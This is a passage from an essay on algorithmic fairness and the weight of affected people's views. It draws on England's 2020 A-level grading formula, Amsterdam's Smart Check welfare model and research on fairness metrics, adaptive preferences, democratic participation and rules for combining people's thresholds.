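1. Take the school's results in the subject over the past three years. Here, 42.7% of students got at least a B.
2. Sort past students across the country into ten bands by their results in GCSEs, the exams they took at 16, and find what share of each band got at least a B at A-level.
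3. Apply those national shares to the school's own past students. If it had been a typical school, 38.3% would have got at least a B.
4. Do the same for this year's students. The result is 43.7%, so they look 5.4 points stronger than their predecessors.
5. Work out what share of students have GCSE results on file, for past and current students separately, and keep the lower figure. Here it is 89%.
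6. Add that fraction of the improvement to the school's past results: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
7. Give out grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Since 47.5% of 35 is about 17, the top 17 students get at least a B.

Two more steps aligned the grades nationally. The teachers' estimates play no part in the calculation above, so the student in 18th place gets a C even if the teacher predicted an A. The student in last place fails because some of the school's past students failed. If a school had no A* in three years and its new students had similar GCSE results to the old ones, the formula would predict no A*, even for its most brilliant student.

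Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' generous estimates where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years. This helped some kinds of school more than others. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees and tend to have small classes, but by 2.0 at comprehensives and only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. In relative terms, the increases were 11% at independent schools, 10% at comprehensives and about 1% at the colleges.

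### An equality analysis and a different complaint

Before using its method, Ofqual tested it on earlier results to see whether the predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, more poor students or more students with special needs, among other groups. Most of the effects were tiny. One of the largest was in GCSE history, where a ten-point increase in the share of white students on free school meals went with an over-prediction of 1.6 points at one grade. Ofqual concluded that there was "no evidence that this year’s process of awarding grades has introduced bias".

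This conclusion concerns whether the method made existing inequalities worse. A student at a school with poor past results could accept it and still object to being graded on those results. In Ofqual's accuracy tests, the method put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a student can lose a university place by a single grade. Ofqual also had to assume in these tests that the teachers' rankings were correct.

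Critics objected before any student had a grade. In a complaint included in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of emails released after a freedom of information request, one critic predicted that students would be judged on their schools' past results "and not on individual merit". The critic added that improving schools would lose out because the method ignored their progress, and asked how the government would protect black and ethnic minority students and those on free school meals. Only this last point concerns the kind of group disparity that Ofqual's analysis covered.

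Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would publish the precise details of the method only on results days, so they could not check it in full beforehand. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted in Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, said the lack of transparency had caused "significant distress for thousands of students".

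When the results came out in August, 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and 2% were higher. Students protested, and within days the government and Ofqual dropped the method. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation later expressed concern, in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, that public bodies had become less willing to use such models for fear of a backlash.

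### Families who distrust the agency

Parents under investigation by child welfare services perhaps have the most at stake, since they can lose their children. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with these services, agency staff and service providers. The participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from their distrust of the existing system. Brown and colleagues suggest that agencies could make people more comfortable by being more open and communicating better.

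This advice assumes that the agency will use a model. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked whether it should. They ran seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. The participants worried that predictive models would preserve or worsen the system's existing problems. They suggested using data to support families instead, and some of their proposals needed little or no technology.

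A researcher's question limits the objections people can express. Cheng and colleagues asked parents and social workers about fairness metrics and got answers about metrics. If Amsterdam had asked its Participation Council only to choose a metric, it might have recorded a preference for equal error rates from people who didn't want any model used.

### What a smaller disparity would have solved

One way to separate these objections is to ask whether each would remain if the measured disparity fell to zero.

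| Objection | Where people raised it | If the measured disparity were zero |
|---|---|---|
| The model may disadvantage a group | Amsterdam, A-levels, child welfare | Mostly answered, except for groups nobody measured |
| The purpose is wrong, or too minor to justify scoring everyone | Amsterdam | Remains |
| The data describe other people or the past | Amsterdam, A-levels | Remains |
| Errors are hard to see or correct | Amsterdam, A-levels | Remains |
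| The institution is not trustworthy | Amsterdam, child welfare | Remains |

Mitigation methods address only the first objection. It is also often the easiest to prove, so critics may rely on it even when they care more about something else. In France, campaigners were taking the national welfare authority to court in 2025 over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. The authority told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. An audit that found no disparity would weaken the case, but it might not persuade people who think the state should not score benefit recipients. Amnesty International and some recipients in the Netherlands object to AI in social services generally.

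The objections can also overlap. A student from a poor area might resent being graded on their school's record partly because poor students are more likely to attend schools with weak records. Closing the gap between rich and poor students would then remove only some of the resentment.

### Disparities that stayed in place

There is no clear case in which affected people learned of a disparity and accepted it. The closest examples are disparities that institutions did not correct.

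After stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet had accepted neither the model nor the caseworkers' habits. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. Respondents in the 2018 experiment on discriminatory outcomes, by contrast, had been more lenient with algorithms than with people. The officials may have been stricter with the model because, unlike the caseworkers' habits, it needed someone to approve it and defend it in public.

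A-level exams come closer to being accepted. In 2019, when every student sat them, 43.9% of grades at independent schools were A or above, compared with 19.8% at comprehensives. The 2020 method widened this gap from 24 percentage points to 27. Many people in England object to the gap, but the government had not abandoned exams because of it. The students who protested in 2020 wanted their teachers' grades, which would not have closed the gap either. Perhaps people will tolerate a large disparity if each person's result reflects their own work, or perhaps they see no alternative to exams.

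Ofqual had warned that students with cautious teachers would lose out to students with generous ones, and the reversal brought this problem back in the final grades of 2020. It probably caused less anger because nobody's grade fell, and because students could not easily find out whether their teacher had been cautious.

### Who is missing from the record

Journalists and researchers mostly hear about systems that cause conflict. If a city's model had a disparity that its residents considered reasonable, they would have little reason to investigate it. These cases therefore can't show how often affected people object, or whether they object more to disparities than to everything else.

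The people who speak up may also differ from those who don't. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and the Participation Council had 15 members, some of whom were advocates rather than recipients. Van der Vliet said that everyone was against Smart Check, but recipients who expected it to spare them a pointless investigation would have had little reason to join a council or write a letter. *Rekenkamer kritisch* (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022) reported that the city's audit office had found that Amsterdam often consulted organisations instead of residents. The city has now abolished the council and is relying on such organisations until it sets up a new system.

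In the A-level case, the students whose grades fell had the strongest reason to protest, and the 59% of grades that matched the teachers' estimates drew no news coverage. But silence is weak evidence of approval, since benefit recipients, for example, may be afraid to criticise the office that pays their rent. Nobody seems to have surveyed the nearly 1,600 people whose applications went through Smart Check, and some of those wrongly flagged may never have learned that a model had flagged them.

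## How much weight perceptions should carry

Even good evidence about what people think leaves open how far their opinions should determine what a developer or a city does. If Amsterdam had surveyed the people whose applications went through Smart Check, for example, most of them might have called the model fair while the people it wrongly flagged called it unjust. Or nearly everyone might have approved because the city had described the model in flattering terms.

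### From what people think to what is fair

Srivastava and colleagues, whose participants mostly favoured demographic parity, give the clearest argument for letting perceptions decide the metric. Because algorithms affect people's lives, they write, the most appropriate notion of fairness is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

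1. Fairness metrics conflict, so somebody has to choose between them.
2. No widely accepted ethical principle settles the choice.
3. The system's decisions affect people's lives.
4. The choice should therefore match people's idea of fairness.
5. Experiments can find out which metric matches it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, given the impossibility theorems and the disagreements between ethical theories. The step from the third to the fourth is weaker. A drug's dose greatly affects the patient, which gives the patient a right to refuse it but doesn't make them a good judge of the correct dose. Similarly, applicants may have a strong claim to a say in how a lender treats them without having any special insight into which metric is fair.

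The fifth premise has problems too. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one existing metric represents human judgement well. One of their participants asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" That is a good question, but the participant could not answer it by choosing between two algorithms.

Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics, which studies people's moral attitudes, rather than normative ethics, which evaluates moral standards. But the claim that a developer *should* use the metric people prefer is normative, and no experiment can establish it alone. They also argue, more practically, that a theory of fairness can only do much good if it reflects people's sense of justice. England's 2020 grading method lends this some support, since it collapsed within days because students thought it unjust. But an unjust system would also meet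 this condition if people liked it.

### Whether a majority would be right

One could fill the gap by arguing that people's judgements are a reliable guide to what is fair. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this argument while asking whether experts or affected people should decide which norms AI systems follow. The argument rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it is almost always right.

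But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority among 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is almost always wrong. A large survey therefore helps only if people judge at least moderately well and don't all make the same mistake. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, and that experts could claim the same benefit by voting among themselves.

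Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, doubts that people meet these conditions. In Cooper's view, Srivastava and colleagues assume without saying so that people are good judges of fairness and that they share a single idea of it. The counterexample is affirmative action in the United States, which aims to increase the share of historically marginalised groups among students and employees. Its supporters say it gives people the opportunities that others already have, while some white Americans call it reverse discrimination. (The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions in 2023, which changed the law but hardly ended the argument.)

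The example is a good counter to the assumption that people agree. Srivastava and colleagues did look for differences between groups and found no significant ones. In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of 78% of women and 79% of men, and of 82% of white participants and 72% of other participants. But only about a third of the participants were not white, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Its ten invented defendants are also less divisive than a policy that affects Harvard admissions.

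Cooper's argument works less well against the assumption that people judge fairly. To show that opponents of affirmative action judge badly, Cooper needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from a survey. Cooper calls the policy "fundamentally about trying to promote fairer outcomes", which its opponents deny. Srivastava and colleagues could also fall back on the more modest claim that ordinary people judge no worse than the developers who would otherwise choose the metric. Steingrüber and Baum similarly argue that experts may have biases of their own.

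Cooper's most useful suggestion is that researchers should vary their moral assumptions and check whether their conclusions still hold, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. The hypothetical lender could ask all its applicants which metric they favour, then only group B, then only the refused applicants who would have repaid. If all three prefer equal opportunity, the choice is fairly robust, but if their preferences differ, it depends on whom the lender asks.

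### Prejudice

A large majority is least helpful when its members share a prejudice, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, asked 280 crowdworkers in Britain, India and the United States to describe grids of nine Google image results for searches such as "smart person", which returned mostly men, and "warm person", which returned mostly women. The workers then learned what the search had been and rated how objective the results were. They also filled in a questionnaire that measures hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which is a positive view of women that confines them to traditional roles.

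Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to say that the results for "smart person" and "warm person" lacked objectivity. Benevolent sexism made no clear difference for "aggressive person" (mostly men) or "anxious person" (mostly women), and hostile sexism made none for any search. Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that sexist people are less likely to notice gender bias, but they found a clear link for only one kind of sexism and two of the four biased searches. They also describe some of the correlations as rather weak.

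The totals are more worrying. Only 70 of the 280 workers said the "smart person" results were not objective, and 92 said so about "warm person", compared with 28 for pictures of hot air balloons. So most people failed to report the bias, whether or not they were sexist. Some may have noticed that the pictures were mostly of men and still considered the results objective, since "objective" doesn't mean the same as "fair".

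The best reply is that perceptions can be useful without being counted as votes. In a vote on the "smart person" results, the 210 workers who reported no problem would outvote the 70 who did. But a few complaints are enough if the search company treats each one as a reason to look at the pictures. People often know things that developers don't, as Piotr does about his own income. Asking people for their reasons also makes it easier to discount prejudice, because a complaint about a wrong figure in a file is easy to check, whoever makes it.

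### Adaptation to injustice

People may also accept an injustice because they have got used to it. In *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, the theorist Jon Elster asks why anyone should base a just distribution on people's wants if the distribution has shaped those wants. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by his own preferences, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected to go without, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

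In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes the economist Amartya Sen making this point about people who are hungry and ill but have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Suppose Hanna, who accepts the lender's 9-point gap, grew up in a family that no bank would lend to. Never having expected credit might lead her both to accept the gap and to find the lender's repayment figures convincing. We couldn't tell from her rating of the lender whether low expectations had shaped it.

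It is less clear how common adaptation is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's finding that among British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. She also cites David Clark's conclusion that the evidence for adaptation is limited and hard to interpret. Outsiders can easily see adaptation where there is none, and the philosopher Serene Khader warns against mistaking a practical obstacle for a state of mind. Someone who never applies for a loan may want one badly but know the bank would refuse.

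Some psychologists have proposed a stronger effect. According to system justification theory, people want to think well of themselves, their group and their society. These wishes conflict for people near the bottom, and the theory's proponents predicted that such people would sometimes resolve the conflict by defending the system even more than people at the top do. If this happened generally, disadvantaged applicants' approval should carry very little weight.

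Large studies mostly find the opposite. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, analysed surveys of 151,794 people and found that the average effect was usually close to zero or ran the other way. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, asked 12,788 people in 30 countries to place themselves on a ten-rung social ladder and rate how legitimate their society was. On a scale of 0 to 100, people on the top rung rated it about 15 points higher than people on the bottom rung. Most of the samples consisted of students, so they probably included few very poor people. Brandt and colleagues also list several earlier studies that did support the prediction.

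These results count against the idea that disadvantaged people are usually the system's strongest defenders. But the results don't rule out adaptation, because these people could be more critical than everyone else and still less critical than if they had grown up expecting more.

Adaptation is a better reason to distrust approval than to distrust complaints. If people have learned to expect little, their objections to a disparity should carry more weight, and their silence or contentment less. This reasoning doesn't help with complaints from people who are used to an advantage and resent losing it. Adaptation also doesn't make someone's preferences worthless. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators wholly reject the moral significance of adaptive preferences. Khader recommends that anyone who suspects adaptation talk to the people concerned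 and look for a way forward with them, which seems wiser than correcting their answers for them.

### Approval won by explanation

A lender could also raise its fairness ratings by changing what it tells people. In Juijn and colleagues' hiring study, an explanation raised ratings even though it revealed that the algorithm relied on gender. The workers may have valued the honesty, but higher ratings are poor evidence that an algorithm is fair if an explanation can raise them while revealing something that ought to lower them.

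Offering people control can have a similar effect. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses a 2019 experiment in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. Participants rated the division as fairer when they could try out alternatives, discuss them and overrule the algorithm, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have tried the alternatives and found the algorithm's division best, which would make their approval well founded. But if they simply liked having a choice, a lender could improve its fairness ratings by adding an appeals process that never overturns a decision.

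But people are not that easy to win over. In Lee's experiment, explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make the results seem fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman also report a study by Martin and Waldman in which people would not accept a decision as legitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the outcome was favourable.

The obvious remedy is to give people more information. If the lender persuades Dele by explaining the gap, it could then tell him that prejudiced employers may have lowered the incomes it relies on, and ask him again. His approval carries more weight if he still gives it. Discussion with other applicants might raise points that neither he nor the lender had considered. But a few people can dominate a discussion, as two did in one of the *EARN Fairness* teams, so it makes sense to record people's views both before and after.

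### Reflective equilibrium

In all these replies, people's judgements carry some weight but are open to correction. John Rawls described a method for reasoning this way, called reflective equilibrium. It begins with considered judgements, which people make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. Norman Daniels developed a wider version that also draws on background theories, such as theories of how institutions work and how people form beliefs.

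Suppose someone starts with three judgements about the lender:

- It should approve both groups at the same rate.
- It should not refuse people merely to make the figures match.
- It should not make loans that are likely to ruin the borrower.

Demographic parity explains the first judgement. But the lender could achieve it by levelling down, which conflicts with the second. So the person revises the principle so that the lender may equalise approval rates only by approving more people in group B. Most of the extra borrowers would probably default, which conflicts with the third judgement. The person might conclude that the lender should look harder for good payers in group B, and that somebody else should deal with unequal pay. Someone who cares more about equal approval rates might give up the third judgement instead.

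On this approach, the popularity of demographic parity in the 2019 experiment is a starting point. Participants judged two algorithms, but nobody showed them what that judgement would commit them to in other cases. The experiment might be more informative if researchers pointed out where participants' judgements conflicted and recorded which ones they kept.

Applied strictly, Rawls's restriction to people who don't stand to gain would exclude every applicant and leave the question to people who have never needed a loan. The restriction makes sense given the finding that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it favours them, but it seems better to distinguish what applicants report from how they rate the lender. A refused applicant's account of how the refusal affected them is valuable because they experienced it, even if their overall rating of the lender's fairness should be discounted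 somewhat.

The restriction also misses adaptation, since someone who has adapted can be calm and confident. Daniels's background theories help because a good account of how people come to expect little is a reason to re-examine a judgement that seemed secure. Critics object that a person who starts out prejudiced may end up with a more consistent set of prejudices. That can happen, and two careful people can also settle on different views without either having made a mistake. The lender would then still need a way to choose between those views.

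### Legitimacy and the case against democratising AI

When reasonable people disagree about what is right, nobody can justify a rule just by showing that it is correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill it with a political justification, that the rule is legitimate because the people subject to it had a say. A parliament can have the authority to pass a tax law that many citizens consider unjust, and they may be right. Perceptions could give a fairness metric the same kind of legitimacy without proving that it is fair.

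How much weight perceptions should carry depends partly on whether people can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI system's rules coerce its users only if they have no reasonable alternative. An applicant who dislikes one lender's metric can try another lender, unless all lenders use the same scoring model. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam could not apply to another city, so the case for giving applicants a say was much stronger there. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that somebody has to choose the rules for any vote or discussion, and people can disagree about those rules too.

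Wielinga and Buijsman think people should have a say even if it doesn't improve the outcome. Their first argument starts from research showing that people find procedures fairer when they can speak and when the decision maker seems willing to consider their needs. Like the argument of Srivastava and colleagues, it infers what is fair from what people find fair without justifying that step. Their second argument avoids this problem by drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others determine the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. A benefits office that scores applicants without consulting them fits this description even if the applicants don't mind.

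Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that broader public participation in decisions about AI is a mistake. He raises five objections:

- AI does not create a need for legitimacy that participation would meet.
- Participation duplicates existing institutions.
- It takes resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

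He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The Amsterdam case gives him some support, since the person who stopped Smart Check was an official who would have had to justify it in public, not a member of the Participation Council. But the official stopped it because of its measured bias, which was only one of the council's objections.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply to several of the objections. They say existing laws don't make participation redundant, because legislation leaves many important choices open and civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop algorithms without a political decision to do so. They take the objection about resources more seriously, since the people with most at stake often have the least time and money. They suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern a system, which takes less work than helping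 to design it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and could spend more on it when an AI system poses more risk.

Whether participation is the right response to injustice is harder to settle. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process that represents oppressed groups effectively would probably help, but allow that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. As for short-sightedness, the advocates for benefit recipients in Amsterdam looked well beyond the model, while the city concentrated on it.

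### Evidence, constraint, vote and veto

Much of this disagreement is about what role people's opinions should play. There are at least four possible roles, and they give the hypothetical lender very different amounts of freedom.

| Role | What applicants decide | What the lender decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Nothing directly, but the lender has to look into what they report | The metric, the limit and the model |
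| Constraint | Limits, such as the largest acceptable gap | Any policy within the limits |
| Vote | The policy itself, such as which metric to equalise | How to carry it out |
| Veto | Whether a system, or one use of it, may go ahead | What to propose instead |

Using perceptions as evidence is the easiest approach to justify, because affected people sometimes know about harms that others have missed, and the lender can check their claims for prejudice or error. Reflective equilibrium supports also counting their considered moral judgements, not just their factual reports. The drawback is that an institution can listen to people and then go ahead with its plans anyway, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council.

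A constraint is harder to ignore. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents should have power over a system's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those boundaries. This answers the worry that the public lacks technical knowledge, because deciding how much risk to impose on people is not a purely technical matter. The argument about domination supports it too. But people need to know what their limits would cost. Suppose applicants insist on equalized odds and a gap in approvals of at most 5 points. With these repayment rates, the lender's approval rates for good payers and defaulters could then differ by no more than

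0.05 / 0.18 ≈ 0.28

The difference is now 0.50. If the lender still approved 75% of good payers, it would have to approve at least 47% of defaulters instead of 25%. Some applicants might think this worthwhile, but they can hardly judge without seeing the figure.

The case for a vote is strongest when people can't avoid the system and reasonable views about it differ. The jury theorem adds support only where voters are well informed and don't share a bias. A vote among the lender's applicants might fall far short of those conditions. The lender approved 1,110 of its 2,000 applicants, so if everyone voted according to their own result, whatever policy it had used would win with 55.5%. A majority can also vote for a metric that burdens a minority, and Wielinga and Buijsman doubt that majority voting alone gives minorities a proper hearing. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that some decisions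 belong with laws and democratic institutions instead of participatory projects, and protection from discrimination is a plausible example. Steingrüber and Baum describe ways to combine public and expert judgement, such as asking people which reasons matter and letting experts add or remove some.

The argument for a veto differs from the arguments for the other roles because it doesn't require people to be good judges of fairness. A patient may refuse a treatment that would have worked, and someone who would bear the burden of a risk score might likewise have the standing to refuse it, even if the score treats every group equally. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) objects that many participatory projects take the use of AI for granted and ask people only how to improve it, although a few communities have been able to decide whether to use it at all. *Power to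 the People?* counts refusal and silent protest as forms of participation and cites the Māori data rights movement as an example.

Refusing one burden often means accepting another or passing it on to others. A welfare applicant who refused to be scored by a model could ask for a caseworker instead, and would mostly bear the consequences alone. A council that vetoed the model would be choosing caseworkers, and their biases, for everyone.

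## What an account of acceptable unfairness must specify

Suppose the hypothetical lender runs a survey and announces that people accept a gap of up to 10 points. This seems to justify keeping its own gap of 9 points, but we don't know who answered, what they thought they were accepting, or what they expected to happen if they rejected it. The survey could be good evidence that the gap is tolerable or no evidence at all. To support its conclusion, the lender would have to specify ten things.

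### Ten requirements

An account of acceptable unfairness must first specify whose judgement counts. Even professionals can disagree. Lin Luo and colleagues cite research on lending in which data scientists preferred metrics that compare groups, while lending experts cared mainly about individuals. Refused applicants may disagree with both. If a lender doesn't say whose judgement it relied on, it can present unfairness as acceptable to everyone when only people it doesn't harm have accepted it.

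People can also judge different things: the outcome, the procedure, how the lender treated them, or whether it should score people at all. Hanna accepts the gap, so she has approved of an outcome. If the lender takes this as approval of the whole system, it will overlook Piotr, who can't correct the wrong income in his file, and Dele, who was refused without being given reasons.

A limit on unfairness needs a metric, a unit and a definition of the groups. The 9-point gap is also a 15% lower approval rate, and the same decisions have no gap on equalized odds, so "10%" alone could mean several different policies. Regoli and colleagues point out that people under 30 might do as well as people over 60, even though those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Someone who accepts the gap between broad groups hasn't thereby accepted the gaps between narrower ones.

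People's answers also depend on the alternative they have in mind. Rasel and colleagues cite research on pricing, where customers compare a price with past prices, what other people paid and what competitors charge. Applicants might likewise accept a 9-point gap because last year's was 14, or because they assume a smaller gap would mean higher interest rates. If the lender doesn't record which comparison applicants made, it may keep relying on their answers after a rival has cut its gap to 3 points at no extra cost.

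The cause of a disparity needs a separate entry, because a metric calculated from observed decisions has the same value whatever the cause. Someone who accepts a gap explained by heavy borrowing hasn't accepted one that comes from prejudiced employers. Without this entry, the lender could use approval of the first gap to defend the second. The stakes also need to be recorded, because otherwise a lender could use a limit that people set for store cards to justify the same gap in mortgages.

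People can accept a disparity only if they know about it. Rasel and colleagues describe a study in which users of ride-hailing and delivery apps struggled to tell whether the apps treated them fairly because so much of the process was hidden. If the lender doesn't record what people knew, it can't distinguish those who accepted a disparity from those who were unaware of it. The lender should also record the wording of the question and any explanation that came with it, since both can change the answers.

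Because people will disagree, the lender also needs a rule for combining their answers. If it doesn't set the rule in advance, it can look at the answers and then pick whichever rule gives the verdict it wants.

Some limits should hold regardless of what people approve. They include legal limits, and probably rights such as Piotr's right to correct his file, which other applicants can't give up for him. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) argue in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* that a simple majority should not determine a minority's rights, and that there must be ways to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes. Without such limits, any form of discrimination would become acceptable once it was popular enough. The lender should also name who decides what the limits are.

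Finally, the account must specify how people can contest the limit and when it will be reviewed. In Amsterdam, Smart Check's bias between nationalities changed direction between the first test and the live pilot, so a limit that protected only one group would not have covered the new disparity. Long-term effects are also hard to predict. Regoli and colleagues ask whether favouring women over men with the same income would help to end gender bias in the long run, and say they have no idea. Without a review, the lender would keep relying on a guess about such effects.

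### A person's threshold as a function

Six of these requirements describe the conditions under which one person gives an answer. Person i's threshold, the largest gap that this person accepts, can be written as

tᵢ = fᵢ(o, m, a, c, s, k)

where

- o is what the person judges, such as the outcome or the procedure
- m is the metric, with its unit and groups
- a is the alternative
- c is the cause of the disparity
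- s is the stakes
- k is what the person knows.

Each person has their own function f, because two people can give different answers under the same conditions. Hanna's limits for a gap in approval rates might look like this, with everything except the cause and the stakes held fixed:

| Cause of the gap | Type of credit | Hanna's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy borrowing | Store card | 15 points |
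| Heavy borrowing | Mortgage | 12 points |
| Prejudiced employers | Store card | 6 points |
| Prejudiced employers | Mortgage | 2 points |

She would accept a 9-point gap in the first two cases and reject it in the other two. If she had to give a single number in a survey that didn't mention a cause, it would depend on which case she happened to imagine.

Researchers could study such functions with a vignette experiment. Even if each of the six conditions had only two versions, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, too many for one person to judge carefully, so each participant could judge a random handful. This would show how much each condition shifts thresholds on average, though it wouldn't reveal much about any one person.

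Some people have no threshold. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council who rejected the scoring of benefit applicants altogether would presumably have rejected it even at a gap of zero. Others might think a gap is too small. For example, someone who thinks approvals should follow repayment could object to equal approval rates when the groups repay at different rates. They would need to give a range, perhaps 5 to 12 points, instead of a maximum.

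The remaining four requirements turn individual answers into a limit for the lender:

L = min(B, R(tᵢ for every i in N))

N is the set of people whose judgement counts, and R is the rule that combines their thresholds. B is the largest gap allowed by the limits that nobody can waive. B may be hard to express as a number, since British law, for example, uses a proportionality test. If so, the lender would have to pass the legal test separately. L holds until the next review or a successful challenge.

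### Five thresholds and a 9-point gap

Suppose five people judge the lender's gap under the same conditions and set limits of 0, 4, 10, 12 and 20 points. The first two belong to group B, which has the lower approval rate, and the other three belong to group A.

| Rule for combining the answers | Resulting limit | Verdict on the 9-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2 | Acceptable |
| Median | 10 | Acceptable |
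| Minimum | 0 | Unacceptable |
| Median of group B | 2 | Unacceptable |
| Average of the two groups' medians | 7 | Unacceptable |

The lender could therefore keep its model under two of these rules but would have to change it under the other three, even though people's judgements are the same in every case.

The rules distribute power differently, so arithmetic can't settle which one is right. The minimum gives every person a veto. The median follows the majority, which here consists of the three people whose group has the higher approval rate. Group B's median leaves the decision to the disadvantaged group. The average of the two medians gives the groups equal weight, so each member of the smaller group counts for more.

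The mean depends heavily on extreme answers. If the most tolerant person had said 18 instead of 20, the mean would have been 8.8 and the gap would have been judged unacceptable. Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. The person whose real limit is 4 could answer 0, which would lower the mean to 8.4 and make the gap unacceptable, but would leave the median at 10.

Averaging can also commit a hospital to a moral theory, perhaps without its meaning to. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to average the weights that stakeholders give to different features of an outcome. Choosing the policy that scores best on those average weights is equivalent to maximising utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of everyone's welfare as the method measures it.

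There is a good case for starting with group B's limit and then asking what everyone else would lose if it were met. But this is also an ethical argument, and someone in group A who was denied a loan as a result might dispute it.

Combining people's choices of metric is harder still. Suppose three people rank three metrics from best to worst:

- demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity
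- equal opportunity, predictive parity, demographic parity
- predictive parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity

Two of the three prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity, two prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity, and two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity. So whichever metric the lender picks, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. As *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) summarises it, no rule for combining preferences can satisfy a small set of reasonable fairness criteria at once.

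### Learning a fairness metric from people's answers

Researchers have already tried to build people's judgements into systems. Yaghini and colleagues construct a new fairness metric from people's answers instead of asking them to pick an existing one. Like Heidari and colleagues' version of equality of opportunity, the new metric requires equally deserving people to have the same chances of each level of benefit or harm. But in Yaghini and colleagues' version, participants decide which features may justify unequal outcomes, who deserves more and who benefits more.

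The researchers paid 90 crowdworkers to make these judgements about defendants assessed by software that predicts reoffending. Each worker answered 55 questions: five on whether a feature such as race could acceptably affect a decision, 25 on which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and 25 on which of two defendants would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. The researchers then used a statistical model to convert the choices into weights.

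Most participants considered race morally irrelevant, and they leaned the same way on gender. Yet on average they judged non-white and female defendants somewhat more deserving of leniency. They may have been inconsistent, or may have wanted to make up for disadvantages elsewhere. Yaghini and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the answers, simple averaging and a model that estimates a shared view. The two gave broadly similar weights, except that prior convictions counted for much more in the model.

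This method produces a metric that requires equal chances, but participants never say how unequal the chances could acceptably be. The metric also covers only outcomes, since Yaghini and colleagues deliberately leave out procedures and the causes of disparities. Participants were told whether each defendant would reoffend, which no court could know, and some objected. They were also crowdworkers, not defendants. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't recommend crowdsourcing as a way to settle moral dilemmas.

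### Letting people's models vote

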